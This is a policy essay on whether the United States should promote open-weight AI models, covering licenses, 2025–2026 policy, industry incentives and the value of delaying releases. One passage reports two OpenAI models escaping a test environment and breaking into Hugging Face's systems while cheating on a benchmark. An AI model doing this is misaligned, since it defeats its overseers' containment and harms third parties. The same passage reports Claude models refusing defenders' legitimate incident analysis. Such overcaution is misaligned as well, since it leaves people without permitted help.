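# Promoting American open-weight AI models under slow and fast takeoff

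## Open-weight models and the American policy choice

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a business partner controls, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. The strongest American systems, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, are closed, while most of the capable open-weight models come from China. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 as examples. Some Americans in government and industry want Washington to back domestic open-weight models so that developers around the world build on those rather than on Chinese ones. Critics worry that nobody can recall a model once its weights are released. How much that worry should count depends partly on how fast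 AI improves.

### What a download allows

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model can predict and then produce text, and they hold much of what the model has learned (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone with a model's weights, suitable software and enough hardware can run it without the developer's knowledge.

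Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, but others need specialized machines. Most users of a model as big as Kimi K3 will therefore still rent it, but open weights let them choose a provider. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Krywko that he expected large hosting platforms such as Databricks to offer K3, which would let Moonshot reach customers it lacks the chips to serve.

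People who hold a model's weights can do things that a paid service rules out. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' data there. A developer can train it further on specialist material to produce a new version, called a derivative. A researcher can examine its internal computations, which customers of a closed service never see. Nobody can raise the model's price or replace it with a new version overnight. The company behind a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and shut accounts, but users of open models can sometimes remove the guardrails, as Perrigo (2026) notes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Hedlin thinks they can often do so easily.

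A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Even if the developer deletes the original, anyone who has downloaded the model can keep using it and post it again. A corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. Signatories of a July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights conceded that released weights are beyond the developer's control, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). The developer and its government therefore lose the ability to deny others the model's capabilities later. This loss applies only to the released model. OpenAI and Google, for example, both publish open-weight model families while keeping their most capable systems closed.

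Keeping a model's weights private slows imitation but does not stop it, because competitors can still copy some of its capability through distillation. In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), so that the student picks up much of the teacher's behavior without going through the same training. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that this is common practice because it yields small models that run quickly and cheaply. It also works on a competitor's closed model, since a developer can train on the outputs that a paid service sells.

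### Open source and licenses

Politicians often say "open source" when they mean open weights. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the OLMo family of models, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, so that outsiders can replicate the work. By the definitions in Lambert (2026), *Open Language Models*, OLMo and Pythia are open source, while Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are open-weight only. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because much of their data is published, but not all of it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition, asks for. An organization that adopts one of these models can test how it behaves but can't fully check where it came from.

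A license is the contract that comes with the weights. Permissive licenses such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model if they keep the notice. DeepSeek uses MIT, while Alibaba's Qwen, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 use Apache 2.0. Other developers write their own terms, which Lambert does not count as open source. Some require companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement above a revenue threshold, which is $20 million for Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open. Some demand branding, as Meta did with "Built with Llama," though Lambert observes that such clauses have mostly not caught on. Others forbid certain uses, and the terms of the first three Gemma generations even let Google restrict use remotely.

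Courts have tested few of these license terms. A license restrains only people who have something to fear from a lawsuit. Moonshot can sue a hosting company that ignores the revenue gate, but no clause against misuse will stop a criminal group that already has the weights. License terms also matter to a government that wants foreign developers to build on American models, because a startup choosing between Qwen under Apache 2.0 and an American model with a revenue gate has a reason to pick Qwen.

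### Slow and fast takeoff

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the transition from present AI systems to far more capable ones. In a slow takeoff, capability grows over many years, which leaves time for models to spread and for governments to adjust their policies. In a fast takeoff, capability rises steeply within months or a few years, usually because AI systems take over AI research and each generation helps build the next one sooner.

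Takeoff speed matters because the benefit of releasing a model arrives later than the loss. The benefit comes through adoption, meaning how widely people use a model and build on it. Companies and universities take years to settle on a family of models, and any influence for the country behind it comes later still. The loss occurs on the day of release, and its size depends on what the capability would have been worth had it stayed private.

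Open-weight models reach a given level of capability later than closed models do, and the importance of this lag depends on how quickly AI improves. According to Hedlin, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. If AI improves gradually, a half-year lead means a somewhat better product. If AI systems come to automate AI research, half a year might separate a system that assists engineers from one that outperforms whole teams of them, and a country that had helped its rivals close that gap would have given up a large advantage.

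But a fast takeoff also makes released models obsolete sooner, so last year's weights may be of little use to a rival once progress speeds up sharply. Which effect is larger depends on how strong the released models are and when they come out, so a forecast of takeoff speed is not enough to settle the policy.

### What promotion can consist of

The government can support open-weight models in several ways, which differ widely in cost. It can help developers get computing power, one of the main expenses of training. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, proposed improving the financial market for computing power so that startups and academics could buy large amounts without long contracts. Public money can also pay for research. The plan recommended that federal agencies work with universities and the wider research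 community on developing, adopting and evaluating AI, as the Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* points out.

The government can support American open models by buying services built on them, which gives their developers a large customer, and by refusing to buy Chinese models, which deprives their competitors of one. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) cites a source familiar with the government's discussions who said that procurement rules and public pressure would take longer than a ban to get American companies to drop Chinese models, but that the effect would be more durable.

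The White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), an executive order President Trump issued on July 23, 2025, established a program to get other countries to adopt American AI technologies, standards and governance models. Companies the government selects get faster export license reviews, priority in federal credit programs and official advocacy abroad, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). The program offers bundles of infrastructure, tools and models. The models can be closed or open, so the program promotes open weights only if officials pick bundles that contain them.

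The cheapest way for the government to promote American open models is to leave them unrestricted. It can do this while blocking Chinese open models or while leaving those unrestricted too, and people in Washington sometimes confuse the two policies.

### US policy from July 2025 to late 2026

In May 2025 the second Trump administration's Commerce Department said it would revoke a Biden-era rule that would have put new controls on chips and model weights, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The Action Plan, released on July 23, said, "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values," as quoted by FedScoop. It argued that open models had "geostrategic" value because they could become global standards in parts of business and in academic research. The plan's commitment was soft. Semafor noted that it left the decision to release a model with the developer and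 asked the government for a "supportive environment." The next month Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in South Korea that the United States was committed to supporting open-source and open-weight models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is trying to catch up* (2025).

Other officials were meanwhile trying to keep Chinese open models out. According to Axios, during 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open-source models. Security agencies considered an advisory against using them. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that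 regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four efforts.

Worries about cyberattacks then pushed the administration toward some oversight of American developers. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (the frontier is the highest capability any model has reached at a given time). Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm WilmerHale, stresses that the government gets no veto over a launch but still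 describes the order as a meaningful shift from the earlier deregulatory line. That same month, the government went further in one case by imposing export controls on Anthropic's models.

Kimi K3 made open weights central to the policy debate. Moonshot unveiled the model on July 17, 2026, promised to publish the weights by July 27, and released them that month. On Moonshot's own benchmarks, K3 generally lost to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 but beat the older Claude Opus 4.8, as well as GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. Within three days of the unveiling, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. According to Brookings, many in Washington had thought China would need months, or more than a year, to match Anthropic's Mythos model, and K3 suggested a much smaller gap. Security officials were most troubled by K3's cyber capabilities, but their alarm was somewhat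 greater than the evidence supported. A joint British and American government evaluation, which Axios reported on July 24, placed those capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models.

Talk of a ban revived immediately. Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. He defended ordinary distillation as vital to open innovation but condemned the "large-scale, covert industrial" kind as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be options. Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* reports that nearly 200 startups asked Trump not to cut off the open models they build on. On July 27, Anthropic responded to its critics by denying that it had ever wanted a ban.

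The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarizes a later New York Times report on the debate inside the government. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent weeks debating how far to intervene. Five sources told the newspaper that the options included sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, although OpenAI also signed the July letter in favor of open weights. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta lobbied against restrictions. In August the administration backed off for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

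The administration had already exempted American open models from the new testing regime. On August 4 officials discussed the finished framework with AI companies. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that only makers of closed models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would need to submit them. The White House does not plan to publish the text. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Chan said the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. Stan (2026) noted in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies for national security that month. At that point, the August policy looked more like a decision not to restrict open models than a funded program to support them.

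Federal actions in the autumn bore on the question indirectly. On September 29 Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so newer federal documents may use "SI." In mid-November the White House told the Commerce Department to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips remotely. Hours later Trump said that he understood "both sides" of the debate and had not yet made a decision, as Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman (2026) reported in *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*. Closing off remote access would limit the computing power Chinese labs have to train their next models, but it would not affect the weights they have already published.

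### Three policies

Under unrestricted promotion, the government supports American open-weight models however capable they are. Under capped release, it supports them up to a tested capability limit, and stronger models stay closed. Under no promotion, it gives open-weight models no public support and puts the national effort into closed frontier models.

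## The case for promoting American open-weight models

Supporters of American open models argue first that there are too few good ones. When Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models) in August 2025, Chinese labs had overtaken American ones in open releases. He worried that researchers and startups, including those in the United States, would build on Qwen and DeepSeek because no American open model was as good. His main request was for at least one American lab devoted to open models, with 10,000 or more leading-edge AI chips to train them on. The aim was to match the best open models anywhere, so the proposal is a version of unrestricted promotion.

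Much of the industry backed open models a year later. A week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations signed a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They asked policymakers to expand startups' and researchers' access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid restricting open models prematurely. They also wanted the law to leave ordinary distillation alone. The letter does not mention China. The signatories argue mostly that open weights help the American economy by letting businesses avoid paying frontier prices for every task and getting locked into one supplier. They expect customers to reserve the strongest models for the hardest problems and run cheaper, specialized ones everywhere else. If they are right, much of the economic benefit would come from models well below the frontier,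 which supports promoting open models but gives little reason to promote them without a limit.

Microsoft's later copy of the letter (2026) has more than 250 names, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. Most signatories stand to gain from what they are asking for. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell sell the hardware that people need to run a downloaded model. Amazon, Microsoft and smaller hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI rent that hardware out. Uber, DoorDash and Spotify use AI and would presumably like it to be cheaper, as would the startups that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects AI, also signed.

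Anthropic, which did not sign, has an equally visible commercial interest. It sells access to closed models, and good free substitutes would reduce its margins, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a safety reason for his doubts (nobody can revoke released weights). Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that how a company makes money can help predict its position. OpenAI is a partial exception, since it depends on closed models as heavily as Anthropic does and signed anyway. These interests don't refute anybody's argument, but they make the length of the signatory list weak evidence for the signatories' position.

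### From a free download to a sale

The foreign-policy argument comes mainly from essays by Hedlin and by the national-security site Just Security. Its central claim is that a free model can become a platform, a base that other people build products on and then find hard to leave. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* notes that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to train a frontier model, and many can't afford to depend on an expensive closed one. They will therefore pick an open model and adapt it.

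Just Security expects the country that supplies the open models others build on to collect the commercial returns and to have lasting influence over standards and security. For example, an education ministry that wants a tutoring program in its national language can download an open model, train it further on local textbooks and publish the result. A local software company can then build on the ministry's version because the hard language work is already done, and other programmers can write tools for the same model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) emphasizes the "harness," the software around a model that fits it to a task, as Claude Code does for programming with Claude. A closed developer will build only a limited number of harnesses, but anyone can build and sell one for an open model. Universities can teach with open models because students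 can examine how they work. When the ministry later buys chips or signs a cloud contract, its staff will know one family of models well and prefer whatever runs it best.

Supporters expect the advantage to compound because each derivative or tool makes the base model more attractive to the next developer. Switching also gets harder as an organization invests more in a model, and revenue from services helps pay for the next generation. A latecomer then has to be good enough to justify discarding existing work. *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) calls these "crucial years" for open models to find uses, income and reasons for developers to keep training new ones. This explains the campaign's urgency, but the campaign also depends on a slow takeoff because adoption takes years.

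The last step, from familiarity to purchases, is the least certain, but a company can try to design its product to encourage purchases. Amazon's Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter model released on December 1, 2026, is free to download, but Amazon optimized it for its own chips, according to the TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). The standard version on Amazon's cloud produces more than 400 tokens (word fragments) per second. A "Turbo" mode, which runs on a new Amazon chip and is still in limited preview, reaches 2,200, as Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*. Customers who start with the free weights therefore have a good reason to rent computing from Amazon later.

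A country has less control than a company over what its models' users buy. Nvidia publishes a compressed version of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so a Chinese model can help sell American chips. An American model can also run on another country's hardware if its license permits. The national version of the argument works only if a model's origin influences which products people buy to use with it. That would become more plausible if Chinese developers tuned their models for Chinese chips and those versions became the standard ones abroad.

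### Linux and Android

The letter opens with the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. Brookings cites Linux and Android as precedents for profitable businesses built on open systems, though it concedes that the analogy is imperfect. The two cases support different parts of the argument.

Companies can profit from a product whose core is given away. Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, is free, but companies have made a great deal of money from services around it, and IBM bought one of them, Red Hat, for $34 billion in 2019. Linus Torvalds started Linux in 1991 as a student in Helsinki, but Finland gained no obvious hold over the countries that adopted it, and Chinese companies use it as freely as American ones do. National influence over Linux today comes from the institutions that maintain it. In 2024 the project removed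 about a dozen Russian maintainers to comply with sanctions, mainly American ones, but Russians could still run and modify the code.

Linux also gets cheaper to improve as more people use it, because contributors send their changes back to a shared code base. Model developers can learn from what users do with their weights, but they can't usually merge thousands of derivatives into the next model, so somebody has to pay for another large training run. The supply of open models therefore depends much more on a few rich sponsors than Linux ever did.

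Android is closer to what advocates of national influence have in mind, but Google's power over Android comes from what it doesn't give away. The core of the system is open, while Google's app store, maps and other services are closed, and phone makers that want those services have to accept Google's terms. When the United States put Huawei on its trade blacklist in 2019, Huawei could still use the open code, but it lost Google's services on new phones and its sales outside China collapsed. The American government had leverage because those services were closed. Downloaded weights have no equivalent of the app store unless the developer attaches a service that users can't easily replace, as Amazon hopes to do with fast hosting.

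### If American developers withdrew

Advocates argue that an American retreat from open models would change who supplies them without reducing the supply. According to Just Security, shutting down American open development would probably not slow China's progress and would redirect the spread of open AI toward Chinese models. Hedlin argues that closed American models could not fill the gap because open ones are often cheaper and suit businesses and researchers that need to adapt a model or run it privately. Those users would have to choose among Chinese models and a few others, such as those from the French company Mistral.

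This argument works well for capabilities that a Chinese lab has already released. An American model as strong as Kimi K3 adds little for a criminal who can already download Kimi K3, but it gives legitimate developers an alternative. The argument is much weaker for American models stronger than the best Chinese open model, because releasing them would make new capabilities openly available.

It also conflates restricting or penalizing open models with declining to promote them. Just Security is responding to a proposal to restrict American releases, and Brookings is mainly worried about regulation that penalizes them. If the government only declines to promote open models, companies are still free to publish them. Meta, Reflection and Amazon all published open models in the autumn of 2026, when the administration's main contribution had been an exemption from testing. The case for public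 support therefore also depends on the premise that companies left to themselves will publish too few models, or models too weak to compete with China's.

### Safety research

Hedlin accepts that users can often strip the guardrails from open models but still considers American leadership safer. The United States has more safety researchers than its competitors and, by the estimate Hedlin uses, about 75% of the world's computing capacity. It could develop ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model before release, or to build guardrails that users can't easily remove, and then spread those methods through its releases. Hedlin compares this to American sharing of nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. He also expects negotiations with China to go better if both countries publish frontier open models, because each would be accepting limits on something it makes.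 If the United States had no such models, its proposals for safety rules could look like an attempt to cripple China's industry.

The first half of this case depends on techniques that must work against people who fully control the weights. Until they do, releasing a more capable American model spreads its capabilities along with whatever safety research went into it. The negotiating argument doesn't need a technical breakthrough, but it assumes that Beijing will want an agreement.

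Another argument is that open-weight models help defend against hackers, and an incident in July 2026 gave it some support. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Hugging Face's staff asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate, but both refused much of the work because their guardrails didn't distinguish analyzing an attack from launching one. The staff then used Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2, which helped them work out what had happened.

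Brookings reasonably cites the episode as evidence that guardrails on closed models can weaken security. Defenders urgently needed a model that would handle hostile code on their own machines. The developer of a closed model could meet part of this need by giving vetted defenders a less restricted version. The incident also weakens any assumption that keeping weights private keeps a model contained, since the intruders were OpenAI's own models. But the model that helped Hugging Face was Chinese in origin, so open weights were useful here whether or not Washington promoted American ones.

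Brookings also claims that open systems can be more secure because anyone may scrutinize them. This argument is weaker for AI models than for ordinary software, because nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to spot mistakes. Outside researchers can still do valuable work with open weights, such as trying thousands of attacks without a company's permission, and their findings may improve later models.

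### Concentration of power

Brookings warns that if a handful of closed developers dominate American AI, they may capture their regulators and win rules that exclude newcomers. The letter's signatories add that a few closed models would be single points of failure for everyone who relies on them. Open weights give customers an alternative. Misha Laskin, chief executive of Reflection AI, put the point more strongly in Constantin (2026), *Reflection's first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2*: "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open."

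Having a model's weights gives users less independence when chips are scarce. Lambert, who wants open models to succeed, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much computing capacity that startups hosting open models struggle to get enough. Hosts face little price competition and can charge large margins, so open models remain far from the cheap commodity their supporters hope for. He thinks closed labs with better economies of scale will win under those conditions. Open weights reduce the power of companies that sell access to models, but some of that power passes to companies that own or make chips. Customers still gain, but they gain less if chip and cloud markets aren't competitive.

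The argument about concentration would apply even if no Chinese lab published anything, so it gives people who care little about geopolitical influence a reason to support American open models.

### The American suppliers in December 2026

American companies released several large open models in the last quarter of 2026. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on its first attempt in DeepSWE, a software-engineering test. The scores come from Amazon (2026), which compared Ergo with its competitors.

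| Developer | Model | DeepSWE score | Main commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ergo | 74.2 | Cloud services and its own chips |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling 2 Small | 67.3 | Helping customers train their own versions |
| Meta | Muse Spark Open | 56.6 | Advertising; license deals with large hosts |
| Reflection | Beam | 42.0 | Services for businesses and government |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 3.7 | Chips |
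| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | Paid access; license deals with large hosts |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM 5.3 | 69.5 | Paid access and services |

A single test can mislead. Nemotron 3 Ultra looks very weak here but scored 78.7 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, where Ergo scored 86.2. Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of Amazon's internal tests but on only one of the nine public ones. Even so, Ergo, an American open model, came close to Kimi on several tests. Two weeks earlier, in mid-November, Lambert had called Inkling 2 Small the best Western open model in a while but still put it far behind Kimi.

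Amazon said customers had asked for an open-weight model from an American provider, according to *AWS unveils open-weight AI model Ergo* (Mzekandaba, 2026). TechCrunch reported that Amazon wanted to offer businesses an American model that would let them keep their prompts and data to themselves. Amazon doesn't need to charge for the weights because it can recover its costs when customers run Ergo on its cloud.

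Meta released the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open in mid-October and presented it as the most capable American open model yet. Reflection released the 501-billion-parameter Beam a day later. Beam's selling point is that it uses fewer tokens per task, which lowers the customer's bill. Neither model matched the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, according to Marshall (2026) in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*. Reflection has Nvidia's backing, deals with several federal agencies and computing agreements worth billions of dollars, according to Forlini (2026) in *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*. It therefore needs open models to become a substantial business, whereas Meta can treat them as a sideline.

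Google and OpenAI release the open-weight models Gemma and gpt-oss, but they earn money from stronger closed systems. A free model can help them reach customers who insist on running their own, but they have an obvious reason not to let it get too good. Arcee, a startup that signed the original letter, has no closed flagship model to protect, but it has far less money. Ai2, the nonprofit behind OLMo, mainly serves researchers. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million, roughly half from each, to Ai2's work on open models for science. That amount is useful for research but small compared with what commercial developers spend.

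### Nvidia after Jensen Huang

Nvidia supports open models because thousands of businesses running their own models would give it many more customers, few of which could replace it. If a few closed labs and cloud companies instead buy most of the world's AI chips, each is big enough to bargain hard or design its own. The wider customer base means Nvidia can lose money on Nemotron and on investments in other open developers and still profit overall. Amazon has almost the opposite incentive on hardware, since customers who run Ergo on Amazon chips don't need Nvidia's.

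Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia for 33 years, pushed this strategy harder than anyone. He funded open-model startups, bought into others and lobbied against restrictions on Chinese open models. *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced his resignation as chief executive and his departure from the board on November 12, 2026, after a two-week scandal over his private life and its security implications. It also reports that the finance chief, Colette Kress, would take over temporarily.

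Nvidia itself seems fairly likely to keep supplying open models. IT168's *英伟达最新表态* (2026) reports that Kress reaffirmed the company's commitment to them on a November 17 earnings call and said Nvidia still planned to expand Hugging Face's platform. Nvidia had agreed in September to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. On December 1, Nvidia announced that the first Nemotron 4 model would arrive in early 2027.

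Nvidia's money for other developers is less certain. Slashdot's *Jensen Huang's Fall Hits 'Open' Models In Boost to Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) quotes a Financial Times report that deals still under discussion included possible investments in Thinking Machines and the chip company Groq and a possible partnership with Reflection. Lambert thinks Huang's funding will "very likely dry up," because Kress's first job is to steady the company and deliver chips to its customers. He also expects open models to miss Huang's political protection if a Chinese one is ever used to carry out a major hack. Nvidia still has a commercial incentive after the change of leadership, so a complete withdrawal seems unlikely. But several American suppliers had been relying on one executive's willingness to make large bets, which supports the claim that private funding alone is fragile.

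### What public money might buy

Some open-weight labs have had trouble raising capital because investors doubt that a company can earn enough from something it gives away. Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment, in which the government would publish performance and safety criteria for a frontier open model and promise a fixed sum to American labs that meet them. It would pay only on delivery and take no ownership stake. Labs could use the promise to attract private investment now. Hedlin thinks the commitment would need to be tens of billions of dollars.

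He also proposes that the federal agencies that benefit most from running their own models give preference to secure, high-performing American open ones, building on the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative. He further proposes that the leading closed labs sell American open developers the right to distill their models. This would give open developers a legal shortcut and closed labs some income. But a closed lab would be helping to create a free competitor, so it would presumably ask a high price or withhold its best model.

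Dylan Patel, who runs the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, doubts that money is the main obstacle. In a podcast that Lambert quotes approvingly, Patel argued that the best American researchers mostly work at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, while the rest are scattered across a hundred startups. He rated Moonshot's staff about as highly as the top American labs' staff and noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and the developers of Grok had regularly fallen behind Chinese labs despite spending more. Ergo, which came out soon afterward, suggests that a rich company outside the usual leading labs can get close. Still, Patel's objection is a serious problem for the ATOM Project's plan, because 10,000 chips are of limited use without a team that can train a leading model on them. An advance market commitment would at least spare taxpayers the cost of a failure, because a lab that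 missed the criteria would get nothing.

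## The case for keeping the strongest American weights closed

An advance market commitment would pay American labs to publish models close to the frontier. People who care more about America's lead than about adoption think that would be a mistake. Their argument has four premises:

1. The country with the most capable AI may gain a decisive military and economic advantage.
2. Publishing a model's weights offers its capabilities to every rival at once.
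3. Nobody can recall the weights if the model proves more dangerous than tests showed.
4. A developer can publish a closed model later but can't close a published one.

Proponents conclude that the United States should keep its strongest models closed, at least until it knows more about where AI is heading. Their argument applies only to models stronger than those rivals can already download, so it doesn't justify a policy of no promotion, which would deny public support to weaker models too.

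### What a lead could be worth

In an essay for the magazine Palladium, Daniel Francis (2026), who runs an AI company that serves police forces, makes the boldest claim about the lead. He notes that atomic weapons and stealth technology gave their first owners only a temporary advantage, but thinks AI could be different if it takes over AI research (recursive self-improvement), because the leader's advantage would then widen with time. The first country to reach that point might hold a permanent advantage, and its models might be able to disrupt other countries' training runs through cyberattacks.

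Francis also argues that, even without AI self-improvement, the country with the best models should end up with better ships, jets and drones, because AI speeds up research in every industry, including defense. That is plausible, but this kind of advantage could erode as earlier ones did. If so, the lead is still valuable, but a government could reasonably trade some of it for adoption.

A published American model would help some rivals more than others. Rivals would skip the research and the training run, but they would still need chips to run the model. A country with many chips and slightly weaker models, such as China, would gain the most.

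Francis also worries that open models could undercut American labs financially. Private customers fund frontier AI in the United States, and research and training can take more than half of a major lab's computing budget. A company that hosts someone else's open model avoids that cost and can charge less than the lab that bears it. Francis thinks Chinese open releases could cripple the American industry this way, whether or not Beijing intends it. By this reasoning, a government that promoted American open models would be subsidizing competition against its own frontier labs. However, Chinese open models were already competing with American labs by the summer of 2026 and had done little visible damage. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reported in late July that businesses were still paying premium prices for Anthropic's models and that the company had reached a valuation of $965 billion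 in May.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Pre-release tests measure what a model can do at the time, using the methods the testers know. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns of a "capability overhang," in which later improvements make a released model much more capable than its safety evaluation suggested. The developer of an open model can't then restrict or withdraw the model. The paper's example is a model with expert knowledge of viruses, which could help unskilled people engineer a biological weapon.

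Biology is also the field where Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects attackers to have the greatest advantage over defenders. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defense would take years. In that case, giving everyone the same model would help attackers more than defenders.

These arguments don't justify keeping every model closed. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research, and asks for a cost-benefit analysis of each release. But even some advocates of openness support some delay. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that publishing Anthropic's Mythos model in July 2026 would have done relatively minor harm. Still, he expects far stronger models to carry more risk, and he favors keeping the best ones under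 controlled access for several months before similar open models appear.

### The value of waiting

The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn during the delay. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed the idea in 1974 while studying whether to build on wilderness, and Claude Henry reached it independently that year.

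As an example with invented numbers, suppose the government is deciding whether to support the release of a strong open model now or wait a year. It thinks there is a 10% chance of a fast takeoff in which the published weights would do the country 500 points of harm. Otherwise, the release will eventually bring 100 points of benefit through adoption. Releasing now also brings 10 points of benefit during the first year, whatever happens later. The expected value of releasing now is 10 + (0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × 500) = 50 points, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it.

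Suppose the government will know in a year which kind of takeoff is coming. Waiting until then reduces the benefit of release from 100 points to 80, because some developers will have settled on Qwen. But the government will then release the model only if takeoff is slow, so it can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 points. That is 22 points more than it can expect from releasing the model now, even though releasing now looked worthwhile.

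More generally, let *q* be the chance of the harmful case, *L* the loss it would bring, *a* the first-year benefit and *d* the later benefit that a delay destroys. Waiting is better when

*qL* > *a* + (1 − *q*)*d*.

This condition does not depend on the total value of adoption, provided that a late release would still be worth making. Someone can therefore believe that adoption matters enormously and still favor waiting, as long as most of its value would remain after the delay.

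Waiting is valuable here because the government does not know what the later effects of a release will be. If it knew they would be worth 40 points, the average in the example, it would learn nothing from waiting a year and would only lose adoption. So someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely still has a reason to wait, because they might be wrong.

### When waiting costs too much

The same arithmetic can favor an immediate release. If the delay loses 60 points of adoption instead of 20, waiting yields only 36 points, while releasing now still yields 50. The two choices break even when the loss is about 44 points. Supporters of open models think the loss could be that large because they expect early adoption to compound. Economists found a similar conflict in climate policy, where emissions may do permanent damage but the money spent on preventing it may also be unrecoverable. The risk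 of an irreversible loss from one choice therefore doesn't settle the decision when the other choice carries such a risk too.

The kind of information a government is waiting for also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time regardless of the decision. That assumption fits takeoff speed fairly well, since Washington will see how fast AI improves whether or not it promotes open models. It doesn't fit whether foreign companies that adopt an American model go on to buy American chips, because nobody can find that out without getting companies to adopt one.

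*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) draws a similar distinction for businesses deciding when to adopt AI. A company that waits keeps its flexibility but learns nothing about using the technology, while one that runs a small pilot learns without committing itself. The paper also cautions that delay counts as an option only if there will be a real decision to make later. If the government postpones a release without saying what evidence would lead it to release the weights, it may be choosing permanent closure without admitting it.

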